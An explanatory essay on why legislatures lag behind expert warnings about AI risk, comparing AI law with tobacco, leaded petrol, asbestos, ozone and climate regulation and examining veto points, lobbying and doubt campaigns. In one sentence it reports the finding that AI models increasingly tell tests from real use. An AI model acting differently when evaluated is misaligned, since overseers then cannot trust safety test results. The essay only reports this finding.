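# Why legislatures are slow to act on warnings about AI risk, and what organised opposition has to do with it

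## What legislative lag is and where a bill can be stopped

Legislative lag is the time between an authoritative assessment of a hazard and a binding law that addresses it. Expert bodies have often reported that a product or technology is hazardous years before any legislature passed a law about it, even where most voters wanted one. Tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases are familiar examples, and artificial intelligence is a current one. In January 2025 an international group of experts published the first *International AI Safety Report*, on the risks of general-purpose AI, systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Almost two years later, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described American states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

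American voters do not seem to be the obstacle to AI legislation. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that 64% of Americans hold that view, and about eight in ten call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, though Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

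### The four parts of the lag

Lawmakers first have to hear of the assessment and accept that it describes a problem a law might deal with. The definition excludes the time scientists take to reach a judgement, which can be many years. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the early warnings about a series of hazards and traces how people used them or failed to. Counting from an early warning will usually give a longer delay than counting from an official body's verdict.

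The problem then needs a place on the agenda, ahead of others that lawmakers also accept as real. Navigator's respondents put AI behind inflation and the economy. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. These findings can both be right, because a voter can weigh an issue heavily without ranking it first, and the exit poll also asked about data centers, which are a local grievance in many places.

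When most people complain of legislative delay, they mean the time it takes to pass a law. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal AI documents and found that enacted measures took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment. The slowest concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which is hardly a contentious subject. The count starts at the proposal, so it leaves out any time that passed before anyone wrote a bill.

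A signed law still has to take effect. Legislators set a starting date, agencies may have to write detailed rules, and opponents can sue or seek amendments. Utah passed a law in 2025 that lets people move their social media data to rival services, then in 2026 moved its start to July 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

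*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines that run on general-purpose models, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags (roughly, slow reporting, slow response by institutions, and slow adjustment of who gains and who loses). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the older term "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Legislative lag is narrower because it starts only when a warning is published, so a legislature's inaction before then does not count.

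### What makes an assessment authoritative

An authoritative assessment is a published judgement of a hazard by a body with recognised expertise and a public mandate. Examples include a surgeon general's report and the report of an international scientific panel. A petition by eminent scientists or an AI executive's warning about his own product may be well informed, but it does not qualify because no public body asked for it and no outsider had to review it.

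The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the series, meets the test. World leaders mandated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the writers had full discretion over the text. Industry reviewers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, commented on it.

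An assessment of this kind can establish that a hazard exists and give some idea of how likely and severe it is. It does not settle which law would be wise, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. They separate risks that have already caused documented harm from others that remain uncertain but could be severe. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A legislator can accept every finding in such a report and still vote against a particular bill because it costs too much, regulates the wrong companies, or duplicates an existing law. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected the science.

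### The route of a bill

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a bill. The US Congress has many, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) goes through them in order. After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles the subject, or in the House sometimes to several. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up. Its chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, and can stop a bill without a vote by not scheduling either. A markup is the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

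Bills that leave committee wait on a calendar, and many never reach the floor. In the House, the leaders of the majority party choose which bills do. They can use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds vote, or they can have the Rules Committee, which generally acts on their behalf, set terms that allow a bill to pass by a simple majority.

A bill is harder to pass in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions. Senators can therefore block a bill by threatening to prolong debate, which is called a filibuster. Supporters then need three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, for cloture, a motion that limits further consideration to 30 hours. They may need those votes twice, because the Senate must first agree to take up the bill. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats after the 2026 elections, so a bill that every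 Democrat supports would still need four Republican votes.

Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely happens. A bill must also become law before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, or start again. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill on companies that train the most capable models (those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train), will reach that deadline in January 2027.

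A bill can be stopped at most of these points without anyone opposing regulation. Lau and colleagues write that in November 2026 some incoming House committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' territory. But the same stops also help anyone who does want a bill to fail. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that a determined opponent has a much easier task than an advocate, who must win at every stage while the opponent needs to win at only one. Outsiders can't tell whether a lobbyist persuaded the chair to drop a bill or the chair never got round to it.

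State legislatures follow a similar process with fewer obstacles. All but Nebraska's have two chambers. A bill goes through committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then to the governor, who can veto it. Few legislatures have anything like the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, but many sit for only a few months a year, and a bill that runs out of time may have to wait for the next session. Most state AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

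Utah's HB 286 was one of the bills that failed in 2026. It would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. Keith writes that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back. When a sponsor withdraws a bill, there is no final vote from which to learn who opposed it and why.

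In the European Union, normally only the European Commission, its executive, can propose a law. The proposal goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each prepares its own position, and neither has a deadline at this first reading. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the Union's population, so four or more countries with over 35% of the population can block one. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt the result. If they cannot agree, the proposal goes to a second reading and then to a conciliation committee, and it does not become law if conciliation fails. No president can veto the law, but the Commission can withdraw its proposal during the process. The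 duties a law imposes often take effect in stages, and the Union can revise them before they apply.

### Lobbying, election money and preemption

Organised opposition consists of companies, trade associations, donors and advocacy groups that act together to stop, weaken or postpone a law. They routinely lobby by meeting legislators and their staff, testifying, and sending letters and suggested wording. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

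Election money moves through other channels, including super PACs and nonprofits. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must name its donors, but a nonprofit that runs issue ads generally does not have to. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public may see only the nonprofit's name. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation of AI, uses both forms. The newsletter hrnews1, in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), describes a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run issue ads without disclosing who paid.

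Supporters of regulation are organised too. Public First, which favours stricter oversight and has the AI company Anthropic among its backers, says it has spent over $63 million. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future has spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. According to hrnews1, the side favouring regulation also has a transparency problem.

Many opponents of state AI laws say they want a federal law to replace them. Preemption occurs when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that companies need one standard across the country. His example, in Keith's report, is online safety law, where a company may have to verify its users' ages while other rules restrict it from keeping the personal information needed to do so. Critics of preemption worry that Congress will override state rules and put little in their place. In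 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. EPIC's director replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which bars states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that turns the clause into a floor. A company could reasonably support the first version and oppose the second, so "for regulation" and "against regulation" are poor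 labels for many of the people involved.

### Lobbying, dissent and doubt campaigns

CCIA's letter to the governor of Connecticut was open lobbying. The association signed it, its interest was plain, and its complaint about fragmented rules did not concern whether AI is dangerous. Scientific dissent is different, because an honest dissenter disputes the evidence and believes what she says. There is plenty of room for such dissent about AI, since Bengio and colleagues themselves treat several of the gravest risks as uncertain. Company funding is a reason to check a dissenter's work more closely, but it does not prove bad faith.

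A doubt campaign is a funded effort to make the evidence for a hazard look weaker than its sponsors have reason to believe it is. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies are the standard examples. It is hard to show that a campaign meets this definition, because outsiders usually learn what the sponsors knew only from leaked files or litigation. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 would not meet it. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity, and a critic may fairly call it self-serving, but it concerns the cost of rules, not the evidence of harm. An internal memo conceding a danger that the company denied in public would be evidence of a doubt campaign. Such a campaign may also pay to publicise the work of honest dissenters, but the charge then applies to the sponsor, not the scientist.

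One explanation of legislative lag is that organised opponents use veto points to stop laws that would otherwise pass. Another is that legislatures are slow regardless of who opposes a bill, because their attention is limited and a bill must pass through many stages. Waiting may also often be right, since a law written before the danger is well understood can miss its target and be hard to undo.

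## How long earlier warnings and AI warnings took to become law

Most hazards have several possible start and end dates for measuring legislative lag. The table below shows the time from an assessment by a public body to the first binding law on the subject, and to the first law that seriously restricted the hazard. The asbestos row covers Britain, and the others cover the United States.

| Hazard | Authoritative assessment | First law | First serious restriction | Lag to each |
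|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, July 1965 | Tobacco Control Act, June 2009 | 1.5 years; 45 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | National Academy of Sciences report, September 1976 | Clean Air Act Amendments, August 1977 | Clean Air Act Amendments, November 1990 | 1 year; 14 years |
| Leaded petrol | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding, November 1973 | Clean Air Act, December 1970 | Clean Air Act Amendments, November 1990 (ban from 1996) | 3 years early; 17 years |
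| Asbestos (UK) | Merewether and Price report, 1930 | Asbestos Industry Regulations, 1931 | Ban on blue and brown asbestos, 1985; on all types, 1999 | 1 year; 55 or 69 years |
| Climate change | First report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1990 | Global Change Research Act, November 1990 | No federal cap on carbon dioxide emissions | Months; 36 years so far |

In every row, the first law came within about 18 months of the assessment, or before it, but the serious restrictions took at least 14 years. Some of the early laws required very little. The Global Change Research Act, for example, set up a research programme but put no limit on emissions, so it barely counts as a law that addresses the hazard.

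Other early laws empowered agencies, which sometimes acted long before Congress returned to the subject. American regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, from most aerosol sprays in the late 1970s. The European Environment Agency dates that ban to 1977, several years before most of Europe did anything similar. Anyone who counts only statutes will miss the ban and date the first serious restriction to 1990.

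### Tobacco from 1964 to 2009

On January 11, 1964, the US Surgeon General published his advisory committee's report on smoking. The committee concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men and that the hazard was serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". It did not specify the action, so the length of the delay between warning and law depends on which law one counts as the response.

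Congress passed a cigarette labelling law in July 1965, 18 months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. From January 1966, two years after the report, every packet carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law barred the Federal Trade Commission for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements, which the commission had planned to do.

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, starting in January 1971. If that counts as the first serious restriction, the lag was six or seven years. In the late 1980s Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights and then on almost all domestic flights. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted it in June 2009, a little over 45 years after the report.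 The 2009 law lets the FDA set standards for what goes into a cigarette and review new products before they go on sale. It also bars the agency from banning cigarettes outright or cutting their nicotine to zero, so the lag continues for anyone who thinks the right response was prohibition.

The 45-year figure is the one people usually quote, and it overstates how little happened in between. Federal health surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 21% in 2009. Higher taxes, state and local smoking bans, lawsuits and plain public knowledge had halved smoking before Congress gave any agency power over the product. (The tobacco companies' campaign to cast doubt on the science belongs to the argument about organised opposition.)

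The length of the delay also depends on which warning is counted as the first. An earlier Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, said in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and Britain's Royal College of Physicians published a report in 1962 that reached the same conclusion. Counting from Burney's statement adds almost seven years to the delay.

### When the official verdict is wrong or incomplete

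The start date is much harder to choose for leaded petrol, because the first official assessment was reassuring. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, gives the fullest short account. After workers at plants making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned the conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A committee of scientists then studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers over seven months and reported that it saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel.

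The committee warned that longer exposure might reveal harm that its own study could not, and it urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years the companies that made the additive funded all the research on it. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist, argued that the lead levels doctors called normal were far above natural ones. In 1966 the Surgeon General told a Senate hearing that children and pregnant women might be especially at risk.

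Congress passed a relevant law 45 years after Henderson's warning and a ban 65 years after it. The first law, the Clean Air Act of 1970, gave the EPA power over fuel additives before any federal body had formally found that lead from exhausts endangered the public. The agency announced its first health-based limits on November 28, 1973. EPA (1973) set a schedule for cutting the average lead content of petrol to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

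Health was only one of the agency's reasons for acting against lead. In January 1973 it had already required much of the fuel trade to offer an unleaded grade, because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Manufacturers of the additive sued over the health limits and won at first, then lost on appeal in 1976. The agency suspended enforcement in February 1975, before the first limit was due to apply, and resumed only in 1976. EPA (1985) announced a further cut of about 90%, to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon, from the start of 1986.

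Little lead was left in petrol by the time Congress voted for a ban in 1990. According to EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996), refiners in 1988 used less than 1% of the lead they had used in the peak year of 1970. The statute made it illegal to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles after December 31, 1995, but did not cover aircraft, racing cars or farm machinery. The table's figure of 17 years is correct but rather misleading, because most of the reduction in lead came from an agency using a power that Congress had granted before the agency made its finding.

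By contrast, Britain regulated asbestos soon after an official inquiry, but the rule did little. In 1898 a factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the injuries caused by asbestos dust. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored her report and two similar ones that followed. In the government's own inquiry in 1930, E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them, and in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the trade. The true rates were probably higher, since the inspectors saw only people still well enough to work.

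The British government was exceptionally quick to introduce a first law. Its regulations came within a year of the inquiry and were the first of their kind in the world. But they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, which left out insulation workers and others who handled the finished material and often breathed in more dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. Seventy years after the inquiry, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos cancers were killing around 3,000 people a year in Britain.

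A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen), instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims. Because Greenpeace is a campaign group, the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

### Ozone and climate

The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974, when Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the theory that these gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, broadly endorsed their reasoning in September 1976, and Congress passed legislation in the summer of 1977. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. That was 11 years after the Academy's report but only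 two years after British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Congress passed a law requiring a full phase-out in 1990.

The IPCC finished its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Its text, reprinted by the European Environment Agency, states that a lack of full scientific certainty "should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautionary measures. The convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions. Britain set one for itself in its Climate Change Act of 2008, 18 years after the IPCC report. The US Congress has subsidised clean energy, most heavily in 2022, but has never capped national carbon dioxide emissions. Here too, the count could start earlier, in 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C.

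Britain and the United States had the same IPCC report, so the evidence available to them cannot explain why Britain passed an emissions cap and the United States did not, though it may explain why neither had one before 1990. Countries had differed in a similar way over lead paint earlier in the century. Needleman and Gee note that much of Europe, along with Australia, banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, mainly to protect painters, while the United States did not ban it on interior surfaces until 1971.

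### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published the largest attempt to learn from such histories in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. For the first volume, the agency commissioned 14 case studies, including ones on asbestos and CFCs. It asked each writer when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons to draw from the case.

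The writers found that officials had ignored many warnings, including some that were late and loud. The agency drew twelve lessons from the cases, including long-term monitoring, examining the alternatives to a product before approving it, keeping regulators independent of the industries they oversee, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" when waiting would amount to "paralysis by analysis". The conclusions to the first volume also conceded that too much precaution can lead to lost innovation and lines of research.

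The second volume added 20 case studies (IISD, 2013), including ones on leaded petrol, second-hand smoke and climate change. In its introduction, the European Environment Agency lists recurring reasons for delay. Some hazards were new and hard to understand, and officials had poor or inconsistent information about them. Companies and established scientists resisted. Institutions tended to favour the status quo and the short term. The list supports both organised opposition and general slowness as explanations of legislative lag, but the agency did not try to measure how much of the delay each caused.

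Nearly all the agency's cases are what it calls "false negatives", hazards that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm built up. Because the agency picked warnings that had proved right, its cases can show how governments respond to correct warnings, but not how often warnings are correct. An official who receives a new warning needs to know that as well.

The agency recognised this problem and, for the first volume, invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless regulation. It reports that no suitable example emerged. In 2013 it reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and, according to PreventionWeb's summary, judged only four to be clear false alarms. How much that ratio proves is a question for the discussion of the argument about waiting.

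Many of the writers had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had led the team that found the ozone hole. Herbert Needleman had linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ, and the lead industry attacked him for it. The European Environment Agency disclosed the writers' involvement and asked them to be objective. They knew their subjects extremely well, but they were not neutral about who was to blame.

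### What the International AI Safety Reports concluded

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Surgeon General's report is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It has had three main editions.

The interim report appeared on May 17, 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. Its 75 experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. They agreed that general-purpose AI could do great good and serious harm, but disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and how likely people were to lose control of it. They judged that no existing technique could reliably guarantee that a system was safe.

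The first full report followed on January 29, 2025. It treated several harms as established, including scams, fake intimate images made without the subject's consent, and biased decisions. It found growing evidence for others, such as help with hacking and biological weapons. The experts still differed widely on loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues published the second full report in February 2026. By then the leading systems had become much better at mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models were becoming better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Most companies' management of these risks remained voluntary.

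The reports' conclusions about misuse became firmer between 2024 and 2026. None of the reports contains a finding as direct as the 1964 finding that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so it is less certain when to start counting the delay for AI than for tobacco. The table below counts from January 2025, when the first full report was published. A reader who thinks the count should start only once harm is documented would choose a different date for each risk.

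### AI laws before and after the full report

| Jurisdiction | Law | Adopted | Main duties apply | Timing against January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | 18 months before |
| European Union | AI Act | May 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | 8 months before |
| Colorado | SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Due June 2026; replaced in May 2026 | 8 months before |
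| South Korea | AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | 1 month before |
| California | SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 months after |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 11 months after |
| US Congress | No comprehensive law | – | – | 22 months and counting in December 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | – | – | No frontier AI bill in the government's September 2026 update |

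Four of these jurisdictions had an AI law before the full report existed, so their lag is negative and it makes little sense to call them slow to act on its warning. Measuring from the interim report does not give a meaningful lag for the European Union either. The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on May 21, 2024, four days after the interim report came out, but the Commission had proposed the law more than three years earlier.

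Before the full report, the European Union and South Korea had legislated on the risks that most concern Bengio and colleagues, while the laws of China and Colorado cover those risks much less. China's measures, which its regulators issued without a vote of the legislature, largely govern what a chatbot may say and what data its makers may train it on. Colorado's original law was about discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the final text requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. South Korea's law also has safety duties for very large models.

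The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Measured to the dates when those rules apply, the lag is about three years or more, even though the statute came first.

California and New York fit the ordinary meaning of lag best. Each passed a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, within a year of the full report. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This is process regulation, which sets rules for disclosure, testing or reporting rather than limiting the technology itself. The tobacco record suggests some caution about treating it as a complete response, since the 1965 warning label also came quickly.

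Congress has acted on a narrow part of the problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The full report had listed such images among the established harms less than four months earlier, but it cannot have prompted the bill, which its sponsors first introduced in June 2024. In 2026 the National Law Review described the act as a sign that Congress prefers narrow measures, and judged a comprehensive AI law unlikely in the near term. It also pointed to the American Leadership in AI Act, a bipartisan bill of April 2026 that gathers more than 20 earlier proposals. That bill leaves most of the hard questions open: who would be liable for harm, which requirements would be mandatory and whether federal law would override state law.

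That judgement came before Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law, and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties had also formed a caucus on AI safety.

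Britain hosted the summit that commissioned the reports, but it has less binding law on frontier AI than California does. Ministers have instead relied on existing regulators and on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

### Comparing the lag with the speed of AI

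A delay of two years would be short compared with those in the first table, but it may be long for a technology that changes quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures that change by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used METR's data at an 80% success rate and estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months".

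If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of L months. With a doubling time of four months, an 18-month delay multiplies it by 2^4.5, or about 23. If a model could manage a one-hour task when the assessment appeared, its successors would manage a task of about 23 hours when the law passed. The factor is 4 for California's eight months and about 45 for the 22 months that Congress had gone without a comprehensive law by December 2026.

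These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which gives a factor of about 70 over 18 months. The doubling time of about seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025 gives a factor of only 6. METR also warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the most capable models have reached. The figure of 23 illustrates a trend, and nobody has measured it over those 18 months.

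The horizon measures capability, not danger, so a system that can work alone for 23 hours is not 23 times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour. It may be more dangerous because a long cyberattack becomes possible, or less dangerous if its developer has added better safeguards. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related technical work, so they do not cover many of the harms described in the international reports.

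The comparison shows that the thing a law regulates can change while legislators are still writing it. The AI Act's drafters had to add a set of rules partway through because a new kind of product had reached the public. Cigarettes, by contrast, posed much the same danger in 2009 as in 1964, so the long delay led to deaths but did not make the law's subject obsolete.

Asbestos regulators had a related difficulty, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so evidence of harm always reflected the dust levels of decades before. Factories had usually become cleaner by then, and their owners could say the old evidence no longer applied. AI developers can say the same about a study of last year's model. But exposure in the factories was generally falling while officials waited, whereas AI systems have become more capable.

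## The view that organised opposition produces the delay

Cigarette makers, lead additive manufacturers, asbestos firms and oil companies all stood to lose money from the laws that legislatures were slow to pass. Several historians and public health scholars think these companies' organised opposition is the main reason for the delay. The best-known statement of this view is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, made a similar case in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), and the historians Robert Proctor and Allan Brandt did so using the tobacco industry's own files.

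On this view, a handful of companies had the motive and the money to resist regulation, and knew more about the danger than they admitted. They could delay regulation by keeping the scientific argument going, even without winning it, because a legislature that thinks the experts disagree will usually wait.

### Why a few firms organise more easily than millions of citizens

The American economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that cuts pollution benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed. Each person therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it. Companies that would all benefit from defeating a bill face the same temptation, but it is weaker in a small group. Each company gets a large share of the gain, and the others notice if one doesn't pay. Sometimes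 one company gains so much that it would pay the whole cost alone.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million a year each and would be worth $20 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $2 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But suppose the companies can run a $50 million campaign that cuts the bill's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. The campaign would save each company an expected $60 million (0.3 × $200 million) in the first year alone, so any one of them could pay for all of it and still come out ahead.

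Suppose supporters could raise the bill's chances by the same 30 points for the same $50 million. The public would get $600 million of expected benefit. But someone who gives $10 pays for one five-millionth of the campaign, which raises the bill's chances by 0.00000006. Since the donor has only $20 at stake, the expected return is about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of millions for the donation to make sense as an investment.

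People also give to causes for other reasons, such as conviction or anger, which Olson's theory does not explain well. Rich donors and foundations can also stand in for the scattered public. Public First's $63 million shows that supporters of AI regulation can raise large sums, although Anthropic, one of its backers, hardly resembles the small donor in the example. In a chapter on tobacco, the European Environment Agency argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that corporate groups are more likely than others to run a coordinated effort to sponsor, publish and criticise research, because such work is expensive.

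### The tobacco campaign

Lawsuits and leaks have put millions of the tobacco industry's internal documents into public archives, so historians can compare what executives told one another with what they told customers.

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer had alarmed their customers. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, and to amplify scientists who doubted the link. Some people in the industry already took the link seriously. Earlier that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had written in an internal survey that clinical studies tended to confirm a connection between heavy, prolonged smoking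 and lung cancer.

On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers to announce the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). It carried the names of 14 companies and trade associations, including growers' groups. The advertisement, TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the disease had many possible causes. The companies called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to fund research under a scientist of national repute, with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette trade.

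A fair-minded reader could have accepted much of this in January 1954. The main statistical studies were less than four years old, and the Surgeon General would not give his verdict for another ten years. Asking for more research was reasonable then, but the companies kept asking for it long after the research had been done.

The new committee was also less independent than smokers might have thought. Hill & Knowlton ran it for the companies from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had held the top scientific post at the sugar industry's research foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes the foundation as a body set up in 1943 to fund research that supported the industry's position.

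The committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to academics at respected universities. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the campaign depended on these grants because they created financial ties between the industry and scientists whose views the public trusted. Many recipients did honest work on the biology of cancer, but their work still helped the companies by keeping attention on causes other than smoking and letting executives say that research was continuing.

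*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines documents from Brown & Williamson, British American Tobacco and other sources, and describes how lawyers helped choose some of the outside projects. Lawyers naturally want to know whether a study will help in court, but the 1954 advertisement had led smokers to expect that disinterested scientists would give the advice.

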